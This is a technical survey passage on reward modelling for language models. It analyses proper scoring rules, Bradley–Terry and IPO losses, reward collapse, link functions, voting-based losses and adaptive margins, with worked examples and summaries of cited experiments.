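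The impossibility result also assumes that the loss uses one outcome at a time. If y and y' are independent ratings of the same response, the average of ½(y − y')² is the variance of the ratings, so squared error on that quantity elicits the variance. A developer who wants to learn how much people disagree about a response could therefore collect ratings of it from two different people.

The number of peaks in a distribution fails the mixture test in the same way. If one distribution peaks only at 1 and another only at 5, their equal mixture has two peaks. So no loss on single outcomes can elicit whether a prompt's ratings have one peak or two. For continuous ratings, the location of the highest peak (the mode) isn't elicitable either, according to *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (2020), even though it passes the mixture test. For ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, however, a loss of 0 for naming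 the right rating and 1 for naming a wrong one does elicit the most common rating.

A developer who wants to know whether a prompt's rewards are spread out or two-peaked can instead learn the whole distribution and read this from it. Landsgesell and colleagues give an example in which the outcomes for each input form two separate bands. The mean falls in the gap between the bands, where there is almost no data, but a model that predicts the full distribution captures both.

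### Scoring a whole distribution of numbers

The usual scoring rule for distributions over a numerical outcome is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which meteorologists use widely. Let X and X' be two independent draws from the reported distribution and y the observed outcome. The loss is

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X'|.

The distance term, E|X − y|, penalises reports that are far from what happened. The spread term, −½E|X − X'|, gives credit for spread.

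Both terms are necessary, because the spread term alone does not depend on the outcomes, and a loss with only the distance term is minimized by putting all the probability on the median outcome. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a criterion that makes this second problem worse by adding the reported variance to the squared error, so a forecaster does best by reporting no uncertainty.

To see why the combination is strictly proper, let F(t) be the probability that X is at most t, and let G(t) be the same for an outcome Y drawn from the true distribution. A point t lies between X and Y with probability F(1 − G) + G(1 − F), and between X and X' with probability 2F(1 − F). Integrating over t gives the expected loss

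∫ [F(1 − G) + G(1 − F) − F(1 − F)] dt = ∫ (F − G)² dt + ∫ G(1 − G) dt.

The last integral doesn't depend on the report. The integral of (F − G)² is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the true distribution is the only best report.

The energy score generalises this by raising each distance to a power γ between 0 and 2:

ES = E|X − y|^γ − ½E|X − X'|^γ.

The score is strictly proper as long as these averages are finite. At γ = 2, however, the reported variance cancels and leaves (mean of X − y)², so any two reports with the same mean get the same score. The score is then still proper, but not strictly proper.

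### What the ranking objective leaves out

The energy score closely resembles Song and colleagues' ranking objective, as a short calculation shows. Take U(z) = z^γ with γ between 0 and 1, and let X and X' be two independent random draws from a prompt's n rewards. Then

sum over pairs i < j of (r_i − r_j)^γ = (n²/2) · E|X − X'|^γ.

n²/2 is constant for a given prompt, so maximising the sum is the same as minimising −½E|X − X'|^γ, which is the spread term of the energy score. The objective lacks the score's distance term, which penalises reports far from an observed outcome y, so only the limits at 0 and 1 stop the rewards from spreading further.

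The table shows the effect of the missing term for γ = 1. Each row is a possible reward distribution. The second column gives the spread term alone, and the other three give the expected CRPS, each for a different distribution of a prompt's true ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Lower is better.

| Reward distribution | Spread term alone | Ratings half 0, half 1 | Ratings 1/8 at 0, 7/8 at 1 | Ratings evenly spread |
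|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | −0.167 | 0.333 | 0.333 | **0.167** |
| Half at 0, half at 1 | **−0.250** | **0.250** | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1/8 at 0, 7/8 at 1 | −0.109 | 0.391 | **0.109** | 0.391 |

With the spread term alone, the best reward distribution always puts half its mass at 0 and half at 1. Adding the distance term makes the best distribution match the ratings in each case, with no change to the formula between cases.

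*Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi, 2026) describes the same two parts for a family of scoring rules that includes the CRPS. It calls them a calibration term, which depends on the outcome, and an entropy term, which measures the report's spread independently of the outcome. In these terms, the ranking objective maximises entropy without any constraint from calibration.

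For a proper rule, the entropy of a distribution is the expected loss from reporting it correctly. For the energy score, this is ½E|X − X'|^γ. The ranking objective therefore selects the reward distribution on the interval that is hardest to predict. In the table, the entropy is 0.250 for the half-and-half distribution, 0.167 for the even spread and 0.109 for the uneven split. The Beta distributions that Song and colleagues derived are the hardest to predict for each γ below 1. They may be reasonable defaults for someone who knows nothing about a prompt's responses, but they carry no information about those responses.

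### Restoring the missing term

Suppose a developer has m numerical ratings y_1, …, y_m of responses to a prompt, as well as a ranking of n responses. The energy score for the n rewards is

(1/nm) · (sum over all i and k of |r_i − y_k|^γ) − (1/n²) · (sum over pairs i < j of |r_i − r_j|^γ).

In the electric-charge picture, the rewards still repel each other, but each rating is now a fixed charge that attracts them. The ratings play the role of Hardin and colleagues' external field, except that they come from observation rather than from a target the developer chose.

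If the number of rewards equals the number of ratings, the loss is lowest when the two lists contain the same values. For the rainbow question, seven ratings of 1 and one of 0 produce seven high rewards and one low one. If raters give all six rolls of the imaginary die the same rating, all six rewards equal that rating. The ranking objective can't produce either result, whatever its utility function.

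The number of rewards can also differ from the number of ratings. With γ = 1, moving a reward slightly changes its distances to the ratings and to the other rewards. The loss is lowest when these effects cancel, which puts the i-th lowest of n rewards at the (2i − 1)/(2n) quantile of the ratings. With eight responses, the best gets the 94th percentile of the ratings and the worst gets the 6th. The rewards keep the order given by the ranking and take their spacing from the ratings. They also no longer need artificial limits, since moving them beyond the range of the ratings would raise the loss.

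The same repair works for the log-sigmoid if U(|X − y|) and U(|X − X'|) replace the powers in the two terms. Any increasing, concave U with a finite value at zero is the sum of a constant, a mixture of functions that rise linearly and then level off, and possibly a linear function. Each of these functions gives a proper scoring rule, so U does too. The repair fails for log z and −1/z, because the distance term goes to minus infinity as a reward approaches a rating. A network could then make the loss arbitrarily low by matching one reward to one rating, however poorly it fit the rest.

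In their response-length experiment, Song and colleagues knew the length of every response, which is the data this approach needs. Given those lengths, a single energy score would be lowest for a distribution with two clumps on the closed questions and an even spread on the open-ended ones, without anyone labelling the questions.

If each rating belongs to a known response, though, a developer can more simply train the reward model with squared error on the ratings, which elicits each response's mean rating. Those means then determine the reward distribution's shape. The energy score is more useful when the ratings belong to other responses, or when the developer wants a model to predict the distribution of ratings for a prompt before seeing any responses.

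### Which distribution the outcomes come from

A scoring rule can elicit a distribution only if the training data contain outcomes from that distribution, or from other distributions that determine it. With ratings, it is easy to use outcomes from the wrong distribution. In the invented table in the first section, five people each rate four stories about a best friend. The 20 individual ratings have a variance of 1.93, while the four stories' mean ratings have a variance of 0.53. The rest of the variance in individual ratings comes from people disagreeing about the same story.

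If a developer fits an energy score to the 20 individual ratings, the fitted distribution will have more than three times the variance of the reward distribution, and more data of the same kind won't correct this. The loss correctly recovers the distribution of single ratings, but the developer wanted the distribution of average quality. To get that, the developer must first average several ratings of each story, or use a model that separates differences between stories from disagreement about each one.

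The learned distribution also depends on which model wrote the rated responses, just as a reward distribution does.

Most preference datasets record which of two responses a person preferred and contain no numerical ratings. A proper scoring rule applied to that choice elicits the probability that each response wins, so any conclusion about the spacing of rewards has to come from those probabilities.

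## What comparisons reveal about rewards

The Bradley–Terry loss combines a link function with a proper scoring rule, the log score. The link function converts the reward gap between two responses into a predicted probability that one beats the other, and the log score measures that prediction against the choice a person made. If many people compare the same responses, the loss is lowest when the predictions match the true win rates. Those win rates then determine the shape of the reward distribution, which can differ between prompts even though the loss is the same.

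### From win rates to reward gaps

Suppose a share p of people prefer response y to response y', and let d be the reward gap r(x, y) − r(x, y'). The expected loss for one comparison is

−p log sigmoid(d) − (1 − p) log sigmoid(−d).

This is the expected log score of a forecaster who believes p and reports sigmoid(d). The log score is strictly proper, so the minimum is where sigmoid(d) = p, which gives

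d = log(p/(1 − p)).

As An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, note, the exception is a unanimous preference, which no finite gap can fit.

The next example has two prompts with four responses each. For the question about New Zealand's capital, two responses are right and two are wrong. A right answer beats a wrong one in 99% of comparisons, and people split evenly between two right answers or two wrong ones. The score gap between a right answer and a wrong one is log 99, or 4.6, and the other gaps are zero, so the scores are 4.6, 4.6, 0 and 0.

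The other prompt asks for a story about a best friend, and each story beats the one ranked just below it in 60% of comparisons. The gap between neighboring scores is therefore log 1.5, or 0.41, which gives scores of 1.22, 0.81, 0.41 and 0. Under these scores, a story should beat the one two places below it 69% of the time and the one three places below it 77% of the time. If people's choices match those percentages, the scores fit the comparisons exactly.

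The ordinary loss gives two clumps of scores for the closed prompt and evenly spaced scores for the open-ended one, without anyone having to label the prompts. The stories' scores cover about a quarter of the range covered by the scores for the answers about the capital, whereas Song and colleagues' losses would stretch both sets from 0 to 1. The ordinary loss also handles the harder cases from earlier sections, giving six equally good die rolls equal scores and scoring the seven right colours of the rainbow 4.6 above "brown".

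This requires good estimates of the win rates. With m independent labels for a pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly 1/√(m p(1 − p)). Even with 25 labels per pair, as in Jiang and colleagues' dataset, a pair of stories with a 60% win rate would have a standard error of 0.41, as large as the gap itself. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 400 labels. If a right answer has a 99% win rate against a wrong one, there is a 78% chance that all 25 people agree, which makes the estimated gap infinite.

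Comparisons with other responses and a network that pools what it learns from similar prompts both reduce these errors. Developers therefore don't need hundreds of labels for every pair, but they do need some information about how often people would disagree.

### When each pair has one label

A single ranking gives one label per pair, so the observed win rate is 100% for every pair on every prompt. A network that fits these labels exactly can't distinguish a 60% preference from a 99% one, and this causes reward collapse. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that a few more labels may not be enough. If 80% of people prefer a response, three people picked at random will all prefer it about half the time.

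Replacing the log score with another proper rule doesn't prevent collapse. Gheshlaghi Azar's team proposed a squared loss in a method called identity preference optimisation (IPO). It is a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model and treats β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) as the reward. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the IPO loss is proportional to

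(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − ½)².

This is the Brier score with a linear link. If the predicted probability of a win is ½ + d, its squared distance from 1 is (d − ½)², the expression above. For an isolated pair with many labels, the gap d that minimizes the loss is p − ½, so the loss recovers the win rate p.

With a single ranking, however, every labelled pair has the same target gap of ½. The scores can't meet all these targets, because two neighbouring gaps of ½ would put the first and third responses a full point apart. Setting the slope of the total loss to zero gives the compromise:

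n · (r_i − average score) = ½ · (number of responses ranked below i − number ranked above i).

Moving down one rank lowers the right-hand side by 1, so neighbouring scores are 1/n apart. Four responses get 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 and 0 on every prompt. This is reward collapse, and it occurs under a proper loss with no limits on the scores.

The table compares the two losses on the two example prompts. The log-sigmoid scores are restricted to a range of 4, as in the earlier four-response example.

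| Loss | One ranking, either prompt | Many labels, capital | Many labels, stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid, range of 4 | 4, 2.8, 1.2, 0 | 4, 4, 0, 0 | 1.22, 0.81, 0.41, 0 |
| Squared (IPO) | 0.75, 0.50, 0.25, 0 | 0.49, 0.49, 0, 0 | 0.28, 0.19, 0.09, 0 |

With many labels, the IPO gap between two responses is the difference between their average win rates. If a comparison of a response with itself counts as an even split, right answers about the capital win 74.5% of the time on average and wrong ones win 25.5%, so the gap is 0.49.

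IPO's finite targets also keep the KL penalty effective when the preference labels are consistent. In one experiment, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues labelled each pair among three actions once, with labels that fit a single ranking, and trained a small policy with DPO and another with IPO. The DPO policy ended up always choosing the top action, however strong the KL penalty was, while the IPO policy stayed closer to the reference policy as the penalty grew. But IPO would have given the same three rewards to any three actions whose labels fit a single ranking.

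Shrinking the estimates doesn't separate the prompts either. Statisticians often add half a vote to each side before computing the log odds, which turns a 1–0 result into a gap of log 3, or about 1.1. Every labelled pair on every prompt would then have the same target of 1.1.

### Prompt-dependent utilities with noisy labels

Song's response-length experiment used noise-free rankings, but people often disagree. When several people compare the same pair, training with a utility function U maximises

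p · U(d) + (1 − p) · U(−d).

With U(z) = z, the utility proposed for closed prompts, the expected utility for a pair of responses is (2p − 1)d, where p is the probability that the first response wins and d is its reward minus the second's. In the sum over all pairs, each response's reward is multiplied by a number that is positive if the response wins more than half of its comparisons and negative if it wins fewer. Maximizing the sum therefore sets the reward to 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, regardless of the margin.

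This works well for the capital question, where both right answers get 1. It also works for the rainbow question, where a strict ranking failed. Each right colour ties with the other six and nearly always beats "brown", so it wins 57% of its comparisons and gets 1, while "brown" gets 0.

But the four stories also get rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, although votes between neighbouring stories split only 60 to 40. If people are equally happy with all six die rolls, each number's true average is exactly one half, and any chance imbalance in a finite sample of votes pushes its reward to 0 or 1.

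For open-ended prompts, Song and colleagues trained with this extension of −1/z:

U(z) = −1/(z + 0.1) if z > 0, and U(z) = z − 10 if z ≤ 0.

Consider two stories that people prefer equally often, and let g be the size of the gap between their scores. Half of the labels contribute −1/(g + 0.1) and the other half contribute −g − 10. Training therefore maximises

−1/(g + 0.1) − g.

The slope, 1/(g + 0.1)² − 1, is positive below g = 0.9 and negative above it, so the maximum is at g = 0.9. Two stories that people like equally therefore get rewards 0.9 apart on a scale of length 1, and either one can get the higher reward. Four equally popular stories get rewards of about 1, 0.68, 0.32 and 0, in an arbitrary order.

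The cause is a kink at zero. When a gap is just above zero, widening it adds 100 units of utility per unit of reward if the direction is right and subtracts only 1 if it is wrong, so any gap is better than none. Once 55% of people prefer one story, the gap reaches its limit of 1, the same as for a right and a wrong answer. Training can also get stuck with responses in the wrong order, because there is a local maximum where a response that loses 60% of its comparisons leads by 0.72. The team's extension of log z has the same kind of kink and also separates an evenly split pair by 0.9.

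One can tell in advance which utilities will recover win rates. At the best gap, p · U'(d) = (1 − p) · U'(−d), so the implied win rate is

p = U'(−d) / (U'(d) + U'(−d)).

If U is smooth and strictly concave on both sides of zero, the right-hand side is one half at d = 0 and rises with d, so each win rate it can produce corresponds to exactly one gap. Of the three utilities that Song and colleagues recommend, only the log-sigmoid meets this condition. With enough labels, it needs no information about the prompt's type.

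Under the formula, each smooth, strictly concave U implies its own link between reward gaps and win rates. When labels are plentiful, using a different U for different prompts therefore amounts to assuming that the same difference in quality produces different amounts of disagreement on different prompts. That might be true, but a developer would need evidence about how people choose, not just a preference for a particular reward shape.

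### How the link changes the gaps

Bradley–Terry uses the logistic link, but other increasing functions can also turn a gap into a probability. The probit link uses the cumulative curve of the normal distribution, and IPO uses a straight line. In a table of DPO variants, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DPO Unchained*, list another one, named after Matushita:

p = ½ · (1 + d/√(d² + μ²)), where μ is a positive constant.

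The choice of link affects how much larger the reward gap is for a 99% win rate than for a 60% one. The links could be told apart by their predictions in the last column of the table, which shows how often A should beat C if A beats B and B beats C, each 90% of the time.

| Link | Gap at 99% divided by gap at 60% | A beats C |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4.9 | 100% |
| Probit | 9.2 | 99.5% |
| Logistic | 11.3 | 98.8% |
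| Matushita | 24.1 | 96.8% |

In the two-prompt example, the link changes the width of one prompt's reward range relative to the other's, but not the basic shapes. The range for the capital question is 1.6 times the range for the stories under the linear link, 3.8 times under the logistic and 8 times under Matushita's. Under any of these links, the right answers tie with each other, and so do the wrong ones. The gaps between neighbouring stories are equal if each story beats the next 60% of the time and the link fits all the win rates. When neighbouring win rates differ, the link also changes the spacing within a prompt.

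Comparisons contain some information about which link is right, because reward gaps must add up. Given the win rates of A over B and B over C, the implied win rate of A over C depends on the link. But telling the logistic from the probit in the 90% example would take roughly a thousand comparisons of A with C, even if the two 90% figures were known exactly. Smaller gaps make this much harder. If A beats B and B beats C 60% of the time each, A should beat C 69.2% of the time under the logistic link and 69.4% under the probit.

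Pooling many pairs makes the task easier. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) proposes learning the link and each competitor's strength together from the data, assuming only that a larger lead in strength never lowers the win rate. The paper's reason is that a link chosen in advance may be wrong, and even the best of several candidates may be a poor one. With only a few responses per prompt, developers would have to assume that all prompts share one link, an assumption that models with prompt-dependent utilities don't make.

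Other researchers avoid the problem by not estimating reward sizes. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, warns that a wrong link can bias the inferred rewards and the policy trained on them, and develops methods that learn a policy directly when the link is unknown. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) uses comparisons only to estimate which of two options is better, which it can do without knowing the link. The paper describes recovering the true rewards without the link as difficult, if not impossible. These methods may produce good policies, but they don't determine how one prompt's rewards should be spaced.

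### A proper loss for every model of choice

*DPO Unchained* (ICML 2026) connects proper losses with a general theory of human choice. Zhou and colleagues start from conditions on people's choices that don't mention rewards. The most important one is a kind of consistency. If people prefer A to B at least as often as D to E, and B to C at least as often as E to F, then they must prefer A to C at least as often as D to F.

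Under these conditions, every response has a score, and the probability that one response beats another is an increasing function F of the score gap d. Bradley–Terry is the case where F is the sigmoid. The theory also allows abstentions, for instance when two responses are too different to compare. When people can abstain, F(d) and F(−d) can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability of an abstention.

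The main theorem shows that any increasing function ψ can be the penalty in a strictly proper training loss, for any increasing link function F. When the model scores one response d higher than another, it predicts that the response will win with probability F(d), and the loss is exactly ψ(d) if the response loses. The penalty ψ doesn't have to be convex or related to F.

The proof constructs the missing half of the loss, which is the penalty when that response wins. Write ℓ₀(q) and ℓ₁(q) for the penalties after a loss and a win when the predicted win rate is q. Reporting the true win rate is best if

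ℓ₁'(q) = −((1 − q)/q) · ℓ₀'(q),

so one can find ℓ₁ by integrating. For example, let ψ(d) = e^d and let F be the sigmoid. The penalty after a win then turns out to be −d. The expected loss is (1 − p)e^d − pd, and its minimum is at d = log(p/(1 − p)), as it should be for a logistic link.

The size of the learned rewards depends on whether the loss fits the model of human choice, so Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that designers can choose a loss without worrying about that model is too strong. Their training objective applies ψ to every comparison with the winner listed first, so the penalty after a win mirrors the penalty after a loss instead of following the formula above. With the exponential penalty, the expected loss becomes p e^(−d) + (1 − p)e^d, which is lowest at d = ½ log(p/(1 − p)), half the gap that the sigmoid link requires. DPO avoids this mismatch because its log loss has mirrored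 penalties that fit the sigmoid.

When a designer uses one penalty for both outcomes, that penalty alone determines how win rates translate into reward gaps. Designers who want the rewards to follow a particular F must either choose a matching penalty or use both halves of the proper loss. The theorem can't be used to choose F, because it guarantees a proper loss for the linear, probit, logistic and Matushita links alike. Yet the ratio of the reward gap for a 99% preference to the gap for a 60% preference varies by a factor of up to five across these links.

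In the paper's experiment, Zhou's team fine-tuned a small version of Google's Gemma 2 with three non-convex penalties and compared each with the convex exponential penalty on AlpacaEval 2. The non-convex penalties won 44.6%, 54.5% and 53.0% of the comparisons, averaged over two runs. So non-convex losses can work about as well as a convex one, but the experiment didn't measure reward gaps.

### Agreement and strength

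A reward gap inferred from comparisons measures how consistently people prefer one response to another, which isn't always the same as how much better it is. Suppose 99% of people prefer a story to a copy of it with a typo in the last line. Bradley–Terry gives this pair a gap of 4.6, the same as for "Wellington" and "Auckland". People agree because nearly everyone notices the typo and nobody thinks it an advantage, but few would say it matters as much as naming the wrong city.

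Comparisons reveal even less when the labels for a pair never disagree. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that comparisons contain information about the size of the rewards if people choose with Bradley–Terry noise, but only about their order if people always choose the option with the higher reward. In the response-length experiment, the longer response won every time, so even a million labels per pair would not have revealed that response lengths were evenly spaced for some prompts and clumped for others.

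The noise also has to come from the right source. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), the log odds that a person prefers one response to another are

attention × (reward gap) + default,

where attention measures how strongly the reward gap influences the choice, and the default is a leaning towards one response that has nothing to do with its reward. A 60% win rate means log odds of 0.41. This could come from a gap of 0.41 with attention 1, a gap of 0.81 with attention ½, or no gap at all and a default of 0.41 in favour of, say, the longer response.

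The paper proves that if attention and defaults can vary freely from pair to pair, any set of rewards can explain any set of win rates between 0 and 1. Neither more comparisons nor a larger network helps identify the rewards, because every set of rewards can fit the data equally well. Even without defaults, the win rates show only which response is better.

This is a worst case, since annotators' attention probably doesn't vary completely arbitrarily. If attention were constant within each prompt, there were no defaults, and the link were logistic, comparisons would recover the relative spacing of each prompt's rewards but not their overall width. A developer could then trust the shape of each prompt's reward distribution, but not comparisons of width between prompts. For instance, if annotators check facts carefully but skim stories, Bradley–Terry will make the reward gaps between stories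 too small relative to those between factual answers. Comparing widths reliably requires some further signal of how strong a preference is.

### When no single score fits

No reward function can match some sets of win rates, whichever link is used. Suppose people compare a comic story, a sentimental story, and the same sentimental story with a typo. The comic story is preferred to either sentimental version by 51% of people, because the choice is a matter of taste and the typo hardly affects it. But 99% prefer the sentimental story without the typo to the one with it. The two sentimental versions must have equal rewards to explain why the comic story has the same win rate against both, but different rewards to explain the 99% preference.

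Bradley–Terry training still produces scores for these stories, but the scores depend on which responses the developer sampled. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the best Bradley–Terry rewards match only each response's average win rate against the sampled responses. A small increase in one response's score changes the expected loss in proportion to the difference between its predicted and actual average win rates. At the minimum, that difference is therefore zero for every response, although the predictions for individual pairs can still be wrong.

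If the three stories appear equally often, the corrected sentimental story scores 0.69, the comic story 0, and the version with the typo −0.78. The fitted model predicts that 67% of people prefer the sentimental story to the comic one, but only 49% do. The sentimental story ranks first because it easily beats the version with the typo. If that version makes up less than about 2% of the sample, and the other two are equally common, the comic story ranks first.

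Munos and colleagues prove that this dependence is general. Whenever the best Bradley–Terry model gets some pair's win rate wrong, another sampling distribution over the same responses would give that pair a different reward gap. If Bradley–Terry is exactly right, changing the sample only changes how many responses fall at each score. Otherwise it also changes the scores, so two developers who sample responses differently could end up with different reward distributions, even with unlimited labels from the same people.

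Bradley–Terry can fit poorly even when each person's preferences are consistent. In another of Munos's examples, three people each rank three responses, but the group prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each by two to one. With equal sampling, Bradley–Terry gives all three responses the same score, so the scores reflect none of these majorities.

Munos's team instead trains a preference model that takes two responses as input and predicts which one people prefer. Such a model can represent both examples correctly. But it doesn't score responses individually, so a prompt no longer has a reward distribution.

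One can also keep the scores and choose how to resolve such conflicts. An and colleagues treat each loss as a voting rule. When responses are sampled equally, Bradley–Terry ranks them by average win rate, which corresponds to the Borda count. Under this rule, a response that beats every other one head to head may not rank first, as happens with the comic story.

*Differential Voting* proposes two losses based on other voting rules. Soft Copeland approximately counts the head-to-head contests each response wins, and Soft Kemeny approximately finds the ranking that disagrees with the fewest individual comparisons. Both rules would put the comic story first. An's team tested the losses on simulated preferences over five, seven or nine alternatives, fitting one score to each alternative. Bradley–Terry failed to find the Copeland winner when preferences were cyclic or nearly tied. Soft Copeland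 found the Copeland winner when a stable majority existed, and Soft Kemeny produced rankings much closer to the Kemeny ranking than Bradley–Terry did.

These losses improve the ordering of responses but make the gaps between their rewards less informative. The Soft Kemeny loss for a pair is sigmoid(−d/τ), where d is the winner's reward minus the loser's and τ controls the smoothing. If more than half of people prefer one response, the expected loss keeps falling as that response's lead grows, so minimising it pushes the gap towards infinity whether the majority is 51% or 99%.

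Soft Copeland would do the same without its penalty of λd²/2, which keeps the gaps finite. The weight λ also affects the relative sizes of the gaps. With the loss's other two settings at 1, the gap for a 99% win rate is 3.0 times the gap for a 60% win rate if λ is 0.1, and 1.6 times if λ is 0.01.

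## Losses that learn how strong a preference is

With only one label per pair, an ordinary ranking loss can't distinguish a slight preference from a strong one. Several research teams therefore let the loss vary from pair to pair, so that the reward gap between "Wellington" and "Auckland" can grow while the gap between two good stories stays small. This requires some indication of which pairs differ a lot, which can come from the labels, the model's own scores, or an extra measurement such as how long the annotator took to choose.

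### A scale for each pair

Hong and colleagues, who had objected that prompt labels may fail on questions with both open and closed parts, give every pair its own scale τ. If d is the winner's reward minus the loser's, the loss for one comparison is

−τ log sigmoid(d/τ) + ρτ.

Training optimizes τ along with the rewards, keeping τ between τ_min and τ_max. The developer sets these limits and the constant ρ. When τ = 1, the loss is the ordinary log-sigmoid loss plus a constant.

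The formula comes from distributionally robust optimisation, a technique for training against the worst case within set limits. Suppose an adversary picks a weight q between 0 and 1 to maximise

−qd − KL(q ‖ ½),

where the KL divergence penalises weights far from one half. The maximum is −log sigmoid(d) − log 2, so ordinary training already amounts to a contest with this adversary. Hong's team multiply the penalty by τ_min and also forbid the divergence from exceeding a limit ρ₀. One can enforce such a limit by increasing the penalty until the adversary stays within it. This raises the multiplier from τ_min to some larger τ, and the adversary's best score becomes, apart from a constant, −τ log sigmoid(d/τ) + (ρ₀ − log 2)τ. So ρ is ρ₀ − log 2.

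To see what τ does, suppose a share p of people prefer the first response in a pair. For a fixed τ, the expected loss is lowest at

d = τ log(p/(1 − p)),

which is the Bradley–Terry gap multiplied by τ. Substituting this gap back in gives an expected loss of τ(H(p) + ρ), where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy of people's choices. This is a straight line in τ, so the best τ lies at one end of its range. If people disagree enough for H(p) to exceed −ρ, the best choice is τ_min. If they mostly agree, it is τ_max.

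The switch happens at a win rate of 80% when ρ = −0.5 and τ is between 0.1 and 5. The best gap jumps from 0.13 at a 79% win rate to 7.2 at 81%. Hong's team also propose a smoother version, which replaces ρτ with ρ₀τ² − τ log 2. The best τ is then the larger of τ_min and (log 2 − H(p))/(2ρ₀).

| Win rate | Log-sigmoid gap | Adaptive gap (ρ = −0.5) | Smoother version (ρ₀ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
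| 79% | 1.32 | 0.13 | 1.19 |
| 81% | 1.45 | 7.2 | 1.50 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 23 | 14.6 |

### What the scale depends on

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that p isn't available in practice. Each comparison has one label, and the algorithm finds its τ from the current reward gap d with a few steps of Newton's method, so τ depends only on d. With the settings above, τ is 0.1 for gaps below 0.14, d/1.39 for gaps between 0.14 and 6.9, and 5 for larger gaps.

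Substituting this τ into the loss leaves a formula that depends only on d, so the loss amounts to another fixed utility function in Song and colleagues' ranking objective. The log-sigmoid's slope falls from 0.5 at a gap of zero to 0.2 at 1.4 and 0.001 at 7. The adaptive loss's slope reaches 0.2 at a gap of 0.14 and stays there until 6.9. The adaptive loss therefore behaves like U(z) = z, the utility that produces two clumps, over most of the useful range.

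Reward collapse therefore still occurs with one ranking per prompt. If scores can span a range of 4, the adaptive loss gives any four ranked responses scores of 4, 3.96, 0.04 and 0, whereas the ordinary loss gives 4, 2.8, 1.2 and 0. Four ranked stories written for an open-ended prompt get almost exactly the rewards that Song and colleagues wanted for closed prompts.

The result is very different if many people label each pair. In the previous section's example, right answers about the capital beat wrong ones 99% of the time, and each story beats the one ranked just below it 60% of the time. The adaptive loss then gives the capital answers scores of 23, 23, 0 and 0, and the stories scores of 0.12, 0.08, 0.04 and 0. The range for the capital answers is 189 times as wide as the range for the stories, compared with 3.8 times under Bradley–Terry. But the difference between the prompts was already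 in the win rates, and the loss only changes the link that converts win rates into score gaps.

A network that hasn't memorised its labels falls between these cases. It scores similar pairs similarly, so its gaps are larger where one kind of response wins consistently, and τ amplifies that pattern. Hong's team tested this on three simulated robots, using the true reward to label each comparison. The table shows the returns of the best policies, averaged over ten runs.

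| Robot | Ordinary loss | Adaptive loss |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,724 | 2,875 |
| Ant | 2,918 | 3,177 |
| Hopper | 1,325 | 1,692 |

The reward models predicted preferences about equally well in both columns, so the improvement in returns probably came more from the sizes of the rewards than from their order. When the team instead picked the reward model with the highest accuracy, Hopper's return fell to 745 with the ordinary loss and 1,135 with the adaptive one. A developer who can't train a policy for every candidate reward model would therefore give up less return with the adaptive loss.

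On the Ant task, the average τ rose with the true difference in reward. The labels always favoured the option with the higher reward, so the network must have learned this pattern from how consistently similar options won. Gaps from the ordinary loss also rose with the true difference, though less steeply. In the best runs for Ant and Hopper, τ could not exceed 1, so the target gaps were never larger than Bradley–Terry's. The benefit in those runs may have come from shrinking the small gaps, but it can't have come from stretching the gaps for strong preferences.

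For language tasks, Hong and colleagues put the same scale into DPO and fine-tuned Llama-2 7B to summarise Reddit posts and answer chat requests. With Claude 2 as the judge, the adaptive version had a higher win rate than DPO or IPO on both tasks. On chat, the smoother version beat the starting model 56.0% of the time, compared with 53.4% for DPO.

The summary dataset also records annotators' confidence in each choice, from 1 to 4, and the average τ was higher for more confident choices. This is the best evidence that the method tracks how strongly people feel their preferences. But because τ is a function of the gap, this result shows only that the model's gaps tend to be larger when people are more confident, which might also be true of ordinary DPO.

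### Margins from the model's own confidence

A simpler way to treat pairs differently is to subtract a margin m from the gap:

−log sigmoid(d − m).

This shifts the loss curve to the right, so the winner has to lead by an extra m to reach the same loss. Meta's Llama 2 project based its margins on additional human annotations. Two methods from 2025 avoid the need for these annotations by computing the margin from the reward model itself, in opposite ways.

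Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, trained reward models for chatbots that play fictional characters. Their reward model keeps its ability to generate text, so it assigns a probability π(y|x) to any response. The margin is

m = log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x),

which is large when the model would have been much likelier to write the preferred response than the rejected one. Fang's team interpret this as confidence that the label is right.

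Grouping the terms by response gives

d − m = [r(x, y_w) − log π(y_w|x)] − [r(x, y_l) − log π(y_l|x)].

The method therefore fits an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to r − log π, and the final reward is that model's score plus the log-probability of the response. If two stories get the same Bradley–Terry score, the more predictable one gets the higher reward. On an open-ended prompt, this penalizes an unusual story even when readers like it just as much.

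The full method agreed with human judgements in 68.8% of test comparisons, averaged over two aspects of role-play, compared with 55.8% for Bradley–Terry. That 13-point gain comes from the margin combined with a language-modelling term in the loss and a procedure that adds training data. With the margin alone, agreement was about 63%.

Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *APLOT*, instead give the largest margins to pairs that the model finds hard. They define a cost for matching a preferred response with a rejected one:

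cost = ½ · (similarity of the two responses) + ½ · (1 − sigmoid(reward gap)).

Similarity here means similarity between the network's internal representations. An algorithm called optimal transport then finds a low-cost way to match all the preferred responses in a training batch with all the rejected ones. Each pair's margin is the cost of the matches for its preferred response.

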